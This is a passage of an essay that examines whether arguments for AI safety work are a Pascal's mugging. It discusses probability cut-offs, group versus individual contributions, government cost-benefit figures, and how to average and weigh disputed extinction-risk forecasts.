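Another answer is that people should apply the test to a whole effort, not to each contribution. Yudkowsky rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts, but he says he means this rule for large projects. Any added dollar accounts for only a tiny part of the probability of success, and he doesn't regard that as Pascal's wager. He would call it one only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives. He was answering a reader who had asked whether it was a mistake to give $100 to his Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a tiny share in a substantial chance of success, and who donated the money after reading his answer.

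This works well for Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is great. It works less well for a defender who relies on skeptics' figures, because Yudkowsky also says he is usually happy to leave a one-off probability of 0.1% out of his calculations. If the baseline risk is 0.38%, all the world's AI safety work would have to remove more than a quarter of it to reach 0.1%. The programme in the example, at one in 26,000, is far below that.

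Without some way of grouping efforts, however, a strict cut-off has strange results. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, observes that under such a cut-off, one person might have to avoid a project that a group of 100 could go ahead with. In the 0.38% example, a cut-off of one in a million would rule out a team of 263 contributors and allow a team of 264.

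The summary of Kosonen's working paper illustrates this problem with an asteroid heading for Earth. People have many defences, each cheap but very unlikely to work. Suppose there are ten million interceptors, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of success. Launching them all would stop the asteroid with a probability of more than 99%, but a person who ignores one-in-two-million chances would launch none. Kosonen concludes that people should plausibly consider what the group can achieve. She thinks $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the probability of extinction by at least one in 100,000, which she doesn't consider negligible.

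A commenter on the summary asked why an individual should care about the group's probability. People choose only their own actions, so those are the only options they can compare. Kosonen discusses two theories that would give the group's probability some weight. Rule utilitarians follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Evidential decision theorists treat their own choice as evidence about what similar people will choose. If a person's decision to join were correlated with the same decision by 300 others like her, her chance of 3.8 in a billion would become slightly more than one in a million. Both theories are controversial, and the commenter doubted that such correlations are strong enough unless they extend to people in other universes.

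Cut-offs on difference-making have a further defect. Kosonen imagines two space programmes for a species that will otherwise last one billion years, and a deliberately high cut-off of just over 2%:

| | Chance of surviving 2 billion years | Chance of surviving 5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 3% | 2% |
| Programme 2 | 4% | 1% |

The two programmes have the same result except in one event, which has a 1% chance of happening. In that event, the first programme gives the species five billion years and the second gives it two billion. Programme 1 is therefore never worse and sometimes better. But someone who ignores any difference with a probability below the cut-off leaves out the five-billion-year outcomes, compares a 3% chance of two billion years with a 4% chance, and prefers programme 2. Critics who apply their cut-off to the probability of making a difference, instead of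 to the baseline probability, need a rule that avoids this result.

A critic could still accept that a probability can be small enough to ignore for each individual but not for the group. In population ethics, Kosonen's *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* relies on this difference.

### How much one person can do

Thornley doesn't conclude that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, because he thinks an individual's chance of averting doom is high, or at least high enough. His reasons are that the situation is very unsettled and that nearly everyone is within about four acquaintances of presidents and the heads of AI companies. A commenter agreed and added that legislators and their staff are fairly easy to meet and often already suspicious of the technology industry.

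This shows that the chance is much better than one in a bajillion, but that is a very low standard. Being four acquaintances away from a president is different from influencing one, and if nearly everyone is that close, the average person doesn't gain an unusually large share of influence from it. If the baseline risk of catastrophe is 0.38%, a person must remove one part in 3,800 of it to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. With a baseline of 5%, the required share is one part in 50,000, and with 0.12% it is one part in 1,200. The head of an AI company might manage that, as might someone who drafts an important law or invents a safety method that every developer adopts, but most people who work in the field probably won't.

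Early researchers had a better case. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, wrote that such a person might believe there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that more and earlier work would solve the safety problem. They might also believe that a team of five, working for their whole careers, would supply 1% of that solution. Multiplying these gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or about one in 17,000 for each member.

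That is almost 16,000 times the share of a contributor in the 0.38% example. The different starting probabilities account for a factor of eight. The rest arises because five people shared the 1% in Wiblin's calculation and 10,000 share it in the example. Wiblin estimated that five people would add 20% to the effort then under way, which implies a field of about 25 people. The field is now far larger, so a newcomer's share is probably much smaller than in 2015. Wiblin says it would be completely reasonable to find his numbers too optimistic, but he wants critics to dispute the numbers rather than dismiss the whole calculation.

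Kosonen assumes a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI over the next century and supposes that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. A $10,000 donation then has a one in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, which equals 0.8 present lives saved in expectation. Spending the same money on malaria nets would save about 2.5 lives. If the baseline risk is 0.38%, the AI donation saves about three lives in expectation, roughly as many as the nets, and at 5% it saves 40. The baseline can therefore determine which donation is better for a donor who counts only people now alive. It hardly matters to a donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million, since even at 0.38% the donation would have to be about $26 million to reach that threshold.

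### Actions that make things worse

All these calculations assume that safety work reduces the risk. A commenter on Thornley's post objected that the stranger in the alley will either fix the coin or do nothing, whereas people who work on AI safety may also cause the disaster. The commenter said most of them think some respected projects in their field are increasing the danger, though they disagree about which ones. For example, a method that makes AI systems more obedient may also make them more profitable and so speed up their development, and slowing down careful companies may help careless ones.

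The expected benefit therefore depends on the chance of averting the catastrophe minus the chance of causing it. Suppose the programme in the example has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount. On average it removes 0.2% of the risk, and each contributor saves six lives in expectation instead of 30. If the chances are even, the expected benefit is zero. If they are reversed, each contributor causes six deaths in expectation.

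A large baseline doesn't protect against this, because it increases the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success. The problem resembles the rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager, except that people can investigate whether a safety project helps or harms. Thornley accepted that people entering the field should take both chances into account. Wiblin allowed that there are strong arguments that nobody can yet tell whether the work helps, or that it would be better to wait.

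### What governments should pay

Thornley's objection has much less force against governments. In a discussion of his post, a commenter said that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. The reply was that this assumption is safe for a government but far too doubtful to leave unstated for an individual. A government that runs the whole programme has a share of one in the formula, which leaves only the baseline risk and the fraction of it removed.

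Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to this case. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they take their risk estimates for the next century from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. They propose measures, mostly against pandemics, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these would reduce the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is a difference-making probability of at least one in 1,000.

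The rest is standard accounting:

1. A catastrophe that kills five billion of at most nine billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays at once but gets the benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion.
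4. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, which is still more than the cost.

With what Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic assumptions, the benefits exceed the costs more than twentyfold. They deliberately leave out future generations, because a policy that treated their loss as overwhelming would impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept it. Their argument is therefore open to ordinary objections about its inputs, but it isn't a Pascal's mugging. The most doubtful input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they call plausible without defending it in full. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures.

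Their result says little about AI by itself, because they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Their method can be applied to that sum alone. Suppose it removes 1% of the extinction risk over ten years, and spread each baseline evenly over its period. The values below use their lowest assumptions ($7 million per life, 7% discount rate) and their central ones ($11.8 million, 3%):

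| Baseline | American lives saved in expectation | Value, lowest assumptions | Value, central assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% by 2100 | 510 | $1.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 0.38% by 2100 | 1,600 | $5.7 billion | $14 billion |
| 5% within 100 years | 16,900 | $60 billion | $148 billion |

On the superforecasters' figure, the $10 billion comes close to breaking even. On the invited skeptics' figure, it costs more than it is worth to Americans. On the AI researchers' figure, it is worth far more than it costs, though their 5% includes outcomes in which most people survive. Here, whether the spending is worthwhile depends on the size of the estimate, as defenders of the reply assume. At 0.38%, the programme's chance of preventing extinction within the decade is about one in 205,000, which is roughly five times Lewis's cut-off but well below Buffon's.

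Spreading the risk evenly over time makes the case look stronger than the superforecasters' dates justify, since they placed more than 90% of the risk after 2050. At a discount rate of 7%, a life saved in 2060 counts for about a tenth of a life saved today. Even if safety work done now still protects people then, a government that took their forecast literally would have to use a low discount rate to justify spending the $10 billion.

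## Whether the reply begs the question

How much a government should spend to prevent human extinction from AI can depend on which estimate of the risk it accepts. People who call the concern a Pascal's mugging reject the usual estimates, so a defender who answers them with a percentage may be begging the question, that is, assuming the claim they dispute. Whether that happens depends on where the percentage comes from. Some defenders give a high estimate of their own, some quote people who doubt the danger, and others argue that anyone unsure whom to believe must end up with a probability too large to be Pascalian.

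### Reporting a high estimate

Suppose a critic says that the chance of AI extinction is tiny, and a defender answers that it is 20%. The defender has contradicted the critic without giving any reason to think the critic is wrong. Citing the AI safety workers who told Brennan 10%, 20% or 50% doesn't help, because the critic already distrusts their judgement.

The same answer works better against some critics' accusation that advocates reason badly because they would demand action however small the probability was. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mainly answers this accusation. Someone who sincerely believes in a 20% chance isn't making that mistake, even if the true chance is far lower. Brennan's example of an ordinary probability is a library that has free ice cream one day a week, which gives a visitor on a random day about a 14% chance. A woman who misreads a map, wrongly concludes that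 her house is on a flood plain and buys flood insurance hasn't fallen for Pascal's mugging. A high estimate can therefore clear the person who gives it of this fallacy, but it can't show anyone else that AI is dangerous.

### Quoting people who doubt the danger

A defender may fairly argue from beliefs that the opponent already holds. Someone who accepts that the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38% can't consistently say that it is below one in a million. The reply doesn't beg the question against such a person, and it succeeds if Lewis's cut-off is the right one.

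The reply has no force against people who never accepted the median. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* how widely the tournament's answers varied. The top quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more, while the bottom quarter gave answers so low that the organisers' graph doesn't separate them from zero. The top quarter of AI experts gave 12% or more, and the bottom quarter gave 0.25% or less. A defender who tells Thorstad or LeCun that "even skeptics" accept 0.38% is citing an estimate from other skeptics.

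The defender may then say that critics ought to defer to superforecasters. An appeal to authority is reasonable when the authority is good, but this one is doubtful because, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 check, participants' accuracy had almost no relation to their views of long-term risk.

The most dismissive superforecasters may also have chosen not to take part. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three of them turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and would rather do crossword puzzles. Three more low answers would not have moved the median of 88 answers much, but others may have ignored the invitation without explaining why. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts also declined, because they wanted to spend their time reducing the risks. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups'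 estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

### Arguing from uncertainty

A defender who can't rely on the critic's own estimate can still appeal to the critic's doubts. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) starts from Ord and his colleagues' point that a tiny estimate may be "dwarfed by the chance that the argument itself is flawed". He is writing about the value of the long-term future, but his reasoning applies equally to the chance of extinction. If a person is 99% confident in a model in which AI is harmless and 1% confident in one in which it is dangerous, the second model may still account for nearly all of their estimate of the risk.

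For two rival estimates, the calculation is:

overall probability = (weight on the higher estimate × higher estimate) + (weight on the lower estimate × lower estimate)

Suppose a critic's own estimate is one in 10 million, but the critic gives some weight to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. A weight of about one in 4,200 is enough to bring the overall probability to one in a million. If the critic's own estimate is zero, the weight needed is one in 3,800. The table gives the weights for other cut-offs and estimates, again for a critic whose own estimate is zero.

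| Cut-off | Weight needed on 0.12% (invited skeptics) | On 0.38% (superforecasters) | On 3% (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Lewis) | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (Daniel Bernoulli) | 1 in 120 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 1 in 12 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 300 |

To keep their own estimate below one in a million, then, the critic must be more than 99.97% sure that the superforecasters' estimate is wrong. A person who deserved that much confidence could expect to be wrong in no more than one of 3,800 such disputes, and hardly anyone is that reliable on questions of judgement. This makes the argument from uncertainty powerful against a cut-off of one in a million. It is much weaker against Buffon's cut-off of one in 10,000, which requires the critic to be only about 97% sure, an ordinary level of confidence for someone who has thought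 about a subject and made up their mind.

This version assumes that the critic should give the higher estimate some weight, not that the probability of extinction is high. That weight is itself a probability that nobody can measure, and a critic may dispute it. But the disagreement is now about whether a group of careful people might understand the matter better than the critic does, and near-certainty is harder to defend on that question than on whether AI will kill everyone.

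People with no idea what weights to use sometimes spread their belief evenly over the possibilities, but the result then depends on how they divide up the problem. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. Grossi argues that someone with no view about the layers should give doom a higher probability than it first seems, because of how the layers are related. If there are four independent layers, each with an even chance of failing, the chance that all fail is 6.25%. Dividing the same protection into 20 such layers makes it about one in a million. Ignorance alone therefore can't show whether the probability is small enough to be Pascalian.

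### Two ways of averaging

The calculation above uses the ordinary average, which adds the estimates after multiplying each by its weight. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted estimates is the square root of their product. It lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. With equal weights, the two methods give very different results:

| Estimates combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
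|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 1 in 10 million | 0.19%, or 1 in 526 | 1 in 51,000 |
| 0.38% and 1 in 100 billion | 0.19%, or 1 in 526 | 1 in 5.1 million |
| 0.38% and zero | 0.19%, or 1 in 526 | Zero |

The ordinary average hardly depends on the lower estimate, but the geometric mean depends on it a great deal. If the lower estimate is one in 10 million, the geometric mean is still about 20 times one in a million, though it is below Buffon's one in 10,000. If the lower estimate is one in 100 billion, about the lowest nonzero answer any superforecaster gave, the geometric mean falls below both. A critic who starts at one in 10 million must also put about 22% of the weight on 0.38% for the geometric mean to reach one in a million, compared with one part in 4,200 for the ordinary average.

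Whether to take the arithmetic or the geometric mean of the two estimates depends on what they represent. Suppose two engineers have different theories about the ground under a bridge. If one theory is true, the bridge has a 0.38% chance of collapsing, and if the other is true, the chance is one in 10 million. An inspector who thinks the theories equally likely has to put the chance of collapse at 0.19%, the arithmetic mean. Over many thousands of such bridges, about 0.19% would collapse, and an inspector who used the geometric mean would expect about a hundredth as many collapses.

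The engineers might instead share the same theory and evidence, and differ only because each guessed roughly at the number of zeros. The geometric mean then makes more sense, because such errors multiply the answer and so tend to cancel on a logarithmic scale. The dispute about AI involves both kinds of disagreement. The concerned researchers and the skeptics in the 2023 project disagreed about how the world works, which favours the ordinary average. But the public's answers shifted by a factor of 600,000 when the format changed, so some of the numbers may be little more than guesses at the number of zeros.

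Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related suspicion about how forecasters report their doubts. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that some forecasting sites use, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. More exactly, as they explain in a note, the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, when the median may be closer to what we would intuitively call the forecaster's true belief. But the mean is what a person needs in order to make a decision. Someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should treat the event as having about a 0.5% chance. (The tournament in any case used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions.)

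### Whether the most alarmed person wins

An ordinary average can let one adviser largely determine the result, which looks uncomfortably like the mugger's trick. Suppose ten advisers have equal weight, and nine of them say one in 10 million while the tenth says 50%. The average is 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the other nine had said one in a trillion. The geometric mean, at about one in 2.1 million, avoids this but has the opposite fault, since a single adviser who says zero makes the result zero.

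The resemblance to the mugger is only partial. His promises have no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 100%, so an adviser given a tenth of the weight in an estimate can raise it by at most ten percentage points. There are also better reasons to give the advisers some weight. The mugger has a motive to lie, no record and no argument that anyone can check. Superforecasters have a good record on short-range questions, though that justifies less weight than defenders usually suppose, and the people who worry about AI have published arguments that their opponents have studied and only partly answered.

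However, the weight should not be automatic. In 2011 the American radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Someone who gave every such announcement a weight of one in 3,800 would have expected at least one to come true after several thousand. Shendruk observes that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so these failures are weaker evidence than they seem, but they are still a reason not to give every such prediction a weight of one in 3,800.

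Theologians are a harder case, because many learned people have spent their lives defending the view that unbelievers face damnation. If study and argument always earned a view a weight of one in 3,800, the original Pascal's wager would return. The two usual objections to the wager, about rival gods and infinite rewards, help here too, but neither is entirely satisfying, and a critic can fairly ask defenders what makes an argument about AI better than an argument about hell. Their answer has to rest on the arguments themselves, because the number of people who believe an argument doesn't show that it is better.

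Thorstad presses this point in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for assigning a disputed claim a modest probability, such as 1%, without offering much new evidence for it. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is very high now but will soon fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 and stay low for a million years or more. Defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority, often rely on this hypothesis because the future is worth less if it is likely to end soon anyway.

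Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can name an alarming possibility. His example is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he says he would readily put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Competing stories about the future can't all be true, so most of them must have very low probabilities. He concludes that a strong claim about the long-term future has a trivial probability by default, and that raising it takes extensive argument.

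The objection works against arbitrary numbers, but it is weaker against AI extinction by 2100 than against the time of perils. The time of perils combines several claims that must all hold, some of them for a million years, whereas AI extinction by 2100 is a single outcome that could happen in many ways and within some people's lifetimes. Unlike the time of carols, people have argued seriously that AI extinction could happen, and an industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to develop the technology that might cause it.

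Thorstad also objects that each use of the gambit lowers the overall probability. If a defender's case needs three doubtful claims to be true, and the defender gives each a 1% chance, the probability of all three is one in a million. Multiplying by a 0.38% chance of extinction brings it down to one in 263 million. A defender can't keep saying "but surely at least 1%" and stay above the cut-offs. Someone who counts only people now alive can avoid most of this reduction, since their calculation doesn't depend on the time of perils or the size of future populations.

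Chappell replies in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration for readers who find it reasonable. He thinks a dystopia like the time of carols is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. He also accuses Thorstad of "stacking the deck" by treating his own starting assumptions as the default and everyone else's as unjustified until they argue for them at length. This complaint about the default seems fair, but it doesn't give defenders a probability to use, because Chappell's essay gives a reader whose starting probability is far below 1% no reason to change it.

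### Who counts as credible

Defenders often say that every credible estimate is well above one in a million. That claim is worthless if they call an estimate credible only when it is high. In another essay, *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell leans towards a risk of about 1%, feels that anything below 0.1% or above 5% is more extreme, and admits that the numbers are basically made up. This is harmless as a report of one person's judgement. But if a defender used 0.1% to 5% as a test of credibility, it would rule out 0.088%, the median estimate of the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers.

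A fair test of an estimate has to depend on something other than the estimate itself, such as whether the forecaster gave reasons and has a good record. The requirement that an estimate leave room for error comes close to breaking this rule, because it counts against extreme estimates for being extreme. But it applies to both very high and very low estimates, and critics can meet it by offering evidence as good as the evidence on asteroids.

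Familiarity with the subject may not be a neutral test. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many of the AI experts surveyed had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with the field were the least concerned about catastrophe. Defenders may conclude that ignorance explains the skepticism, but people who find a danger implausible seldom read much about it, while people who find it frightening read a great deal. Astrologers, for example, know far more about astrology than astronomers do and are also more likely to believe in it. The AI Impacts survey found a weaker pattern, since researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as the whole group.

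### Whether the forecasters are independent

Agreement among many forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached their answers separately. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a crowd is worth when its members make similar mistakes:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Let r be the average correlation between forecasters' errors, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical errors). If r is 0.5, the 29 AI experts in the tournament are equivalent to about two independent forecasters. If r is 0.3, the 88 superforecasters are equivalent to about three. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1 ÷ r. Nobody knows r for AI extinction, since measuring errors requires knowing the right answer.

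The participants' backgrounds suggest that the experts' estimates were substantially correlated. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance doesn't show that the movement gave these experts their views, because people who already worried about extinction had a reason to go. But it does mean that many of them had probably read the same books and talked to the same people, so the experts' 3% estimate deserves less weight than their number would suggest.

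The same fact supports the superforecasters' 0.38%. Only about eight of them had attended a meetup. If all eight answered above the median, excluding them would move the median four places down the ranking. That might halve it, because their answers vary so widely, but it would not bring it anywhere near one in a million. However, superforecasters have their own community and probably share some mistakes, such as expecting AI progress to come too late.

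Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the shared errors push estimates up. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and a technology that powerful might well change it for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They also see a strong overlap between forecasters and effective altruists, and suspect that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These guesses about motives are plausible, but they are not based on measurements. The three superforecasters who preferred crosswords are slight evidence for the guesses.

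They also expect dependence among forecasts to grow. The tournament's medians are now public, and under reciprocal scoring a forecaster can use them as a starting point for predicting others' answers. A median near 0.38% in a future tournament may therefore show only that participants knew the earlier result.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Critics can beg the question too. Their charge of Pascal's mugging requires the probability to be tiny, and they often state this premise as though it were obvious. Saying that nobody has shown the probability to be substantial isn't enough, because an unproved danger may still be likely. Chappell makes a similar complaint about Thorstad's published work on the time of perils, which called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive". A hypothesis with inconclusive support could still have a 1% chance of being true.

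Anyone who claims that the risk of AI catastrophe is above one in a million has to give reasons, and so does anyone who claims that it is below. Someone who makes neither claim and is merely unpersuaded doesn't have to give reasons, but also has no basis for calling the argument Pascalian.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this symmetry where governments are concerned. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that people are using high estimates to justify laws that restrict freedom, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want such laws must justify their probabilities and answer concerns about upward bias. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same scrutiny to low estimates if anyone used them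 to justify restrictive policies.

That is a good reason to demand more evidence before banning something than before paying for research. But it is a principle about coercion, not about how likely extinction is. They don't object to academic forecasting, and they accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. A donor or researcher who acts on an estimate of 0.38% restricts nobody's freedom, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

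In the discussion of the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty about existential risk also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions were unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. Englander agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

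### Critics who reject the numbers

Some critics object to 0.38% because they think such estimates are baseless, not because of its size. Hubinger's public estimate of more than 10%, in September 2026, provoked several attacks on the practice of estimating p(doom). Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and wrote that combining experts' predictions only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. A larger figure or a larger survey would not answer her objection.

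Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of it. They say there are only three known ways for a forecaster to convince a skeptic:

- *Induction* relies on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. Nothing similar enough to AI extinction has ever happened.
- *Deduction* relies on a trustworthy model. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out how the burglar is searching for a hidden jewel. Asteroid forecasts combine induction and deduction, since scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. No such model covers the progress and control of AI.
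- *Subjective judgement* relies on the forecaster's skill. This is all that remains for AI, and they argue that nobody can measure the skill it requires.

They support the last claim with a thought experiment. Two forecasters assess events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. She therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet her record looks almost perfect. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher, we would need on the order of 100 million forecasts with logarithmic scoring, and a trillion with the Brier score. We would need so many because only one event in 100 falls in the range where the two forecasters differ, and even there their scores differ very little.

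This is a serious problem for anyone who defends 0.38% by pointing to superforecasters' general record, since that record wouldn't reveal a habit of overstating rare events. But this doesn't show that superforecasters have the habit. Several of them put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million or less, so they don't all stop at 1%.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Harford (2026) asks what p(doom) estimates are for. He notes that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention and to build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. A perfectly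 accurate p(doom) could be unhelpful in the same way, because it could give the odds of disaster without indicating which disaster to prepare for.

None of these four writers needs the premise that the probability is tiny. Harford wants serious conversations about how to stop AI from killing everyone, and doubts only that swapping estimates is a good way to start them. If probabilities of AI extinction are meaningless, so is "one in a billion", and a critic who rejects all the numbers can't also make the Pascal's mugging charge as it stands. Narayanan and Kapoor do compare the reasoning of some AI safety advocates to Pascal's wager, but they object to multiplying huge stakes by a guess. They also write that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. That figure would be about 0.015%, or one in 6,700, which is 150 times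 Lewis's cut-off. They were commenting on a label, not estimating the risk, but the remark suggests how hard it is to discuss the subject without some idea of how large the risk is.

Such critics need a different account of what makes a probability Pascalian. Chappell's comment on Lewis's essay offers one by making solid support the test. If that is the whole test, raising 0.38% to 5% does not help, because both figures rest on judgement. But Chappell's full criterion is more lenient. A small probability is not Pascalian if it is either robustly grounded or not ridiculously tiny, and 0.38% is not ridiculously tiny. A critic can reply that if the estimate might be wrong by many factors of ten, the real probability may be nowhere near 0.38%.

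Lewis would instead lower a poorly supported estimate and take the result at face value. Starting from 0.38%, the discounts work out as follows:

| Discount for poor support | Result | Compared with one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 in 2,600 | 380 times |
| 100-fold | 1 in 26,000 | 38 times |
| 1,000-fold | 1 in 263,000 | 3.8 times |
| 10,000-fold | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.38 times |

This method has the advantage of making the critic state the size of the discount, so others can ask for a reason. Its weakness is that doubt can raise an estimate as well as lower it. If 0.38% is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low, the average of the three possibilities is 1.4%. Lowering the estimate requires a separate reason to think that alarming claims usually turn out to be exaggerated. The history of warnings about new technologies provides some evidence for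 this, but people usually remember the warnings that failed, and successful warnings often lead to precautions that make the warnings look unnecessary.

Some philosophers would refuse to give a single number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* describes Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Nobody has any basis for a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and many philosophers say that a reasonable person's confidence is therefore a range, for example from 10% to 80%. Elga disagrees. He imagines two bets on the same uncertain claim. The first wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, yet a person with a wide enough range could turn down each bet in turn and see nothing wrong with either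 refusal.

If a range is acceptable, someone whose range runs from one in 10 million to 5% can't say that the risk of AI catastrophe is Pascalian, because most of the range lies above one in a million, or that it isn't, because some of the range lies below. They have to decide on other grounds, such as how much a precaution costs and whether it would be worth taking anyway.
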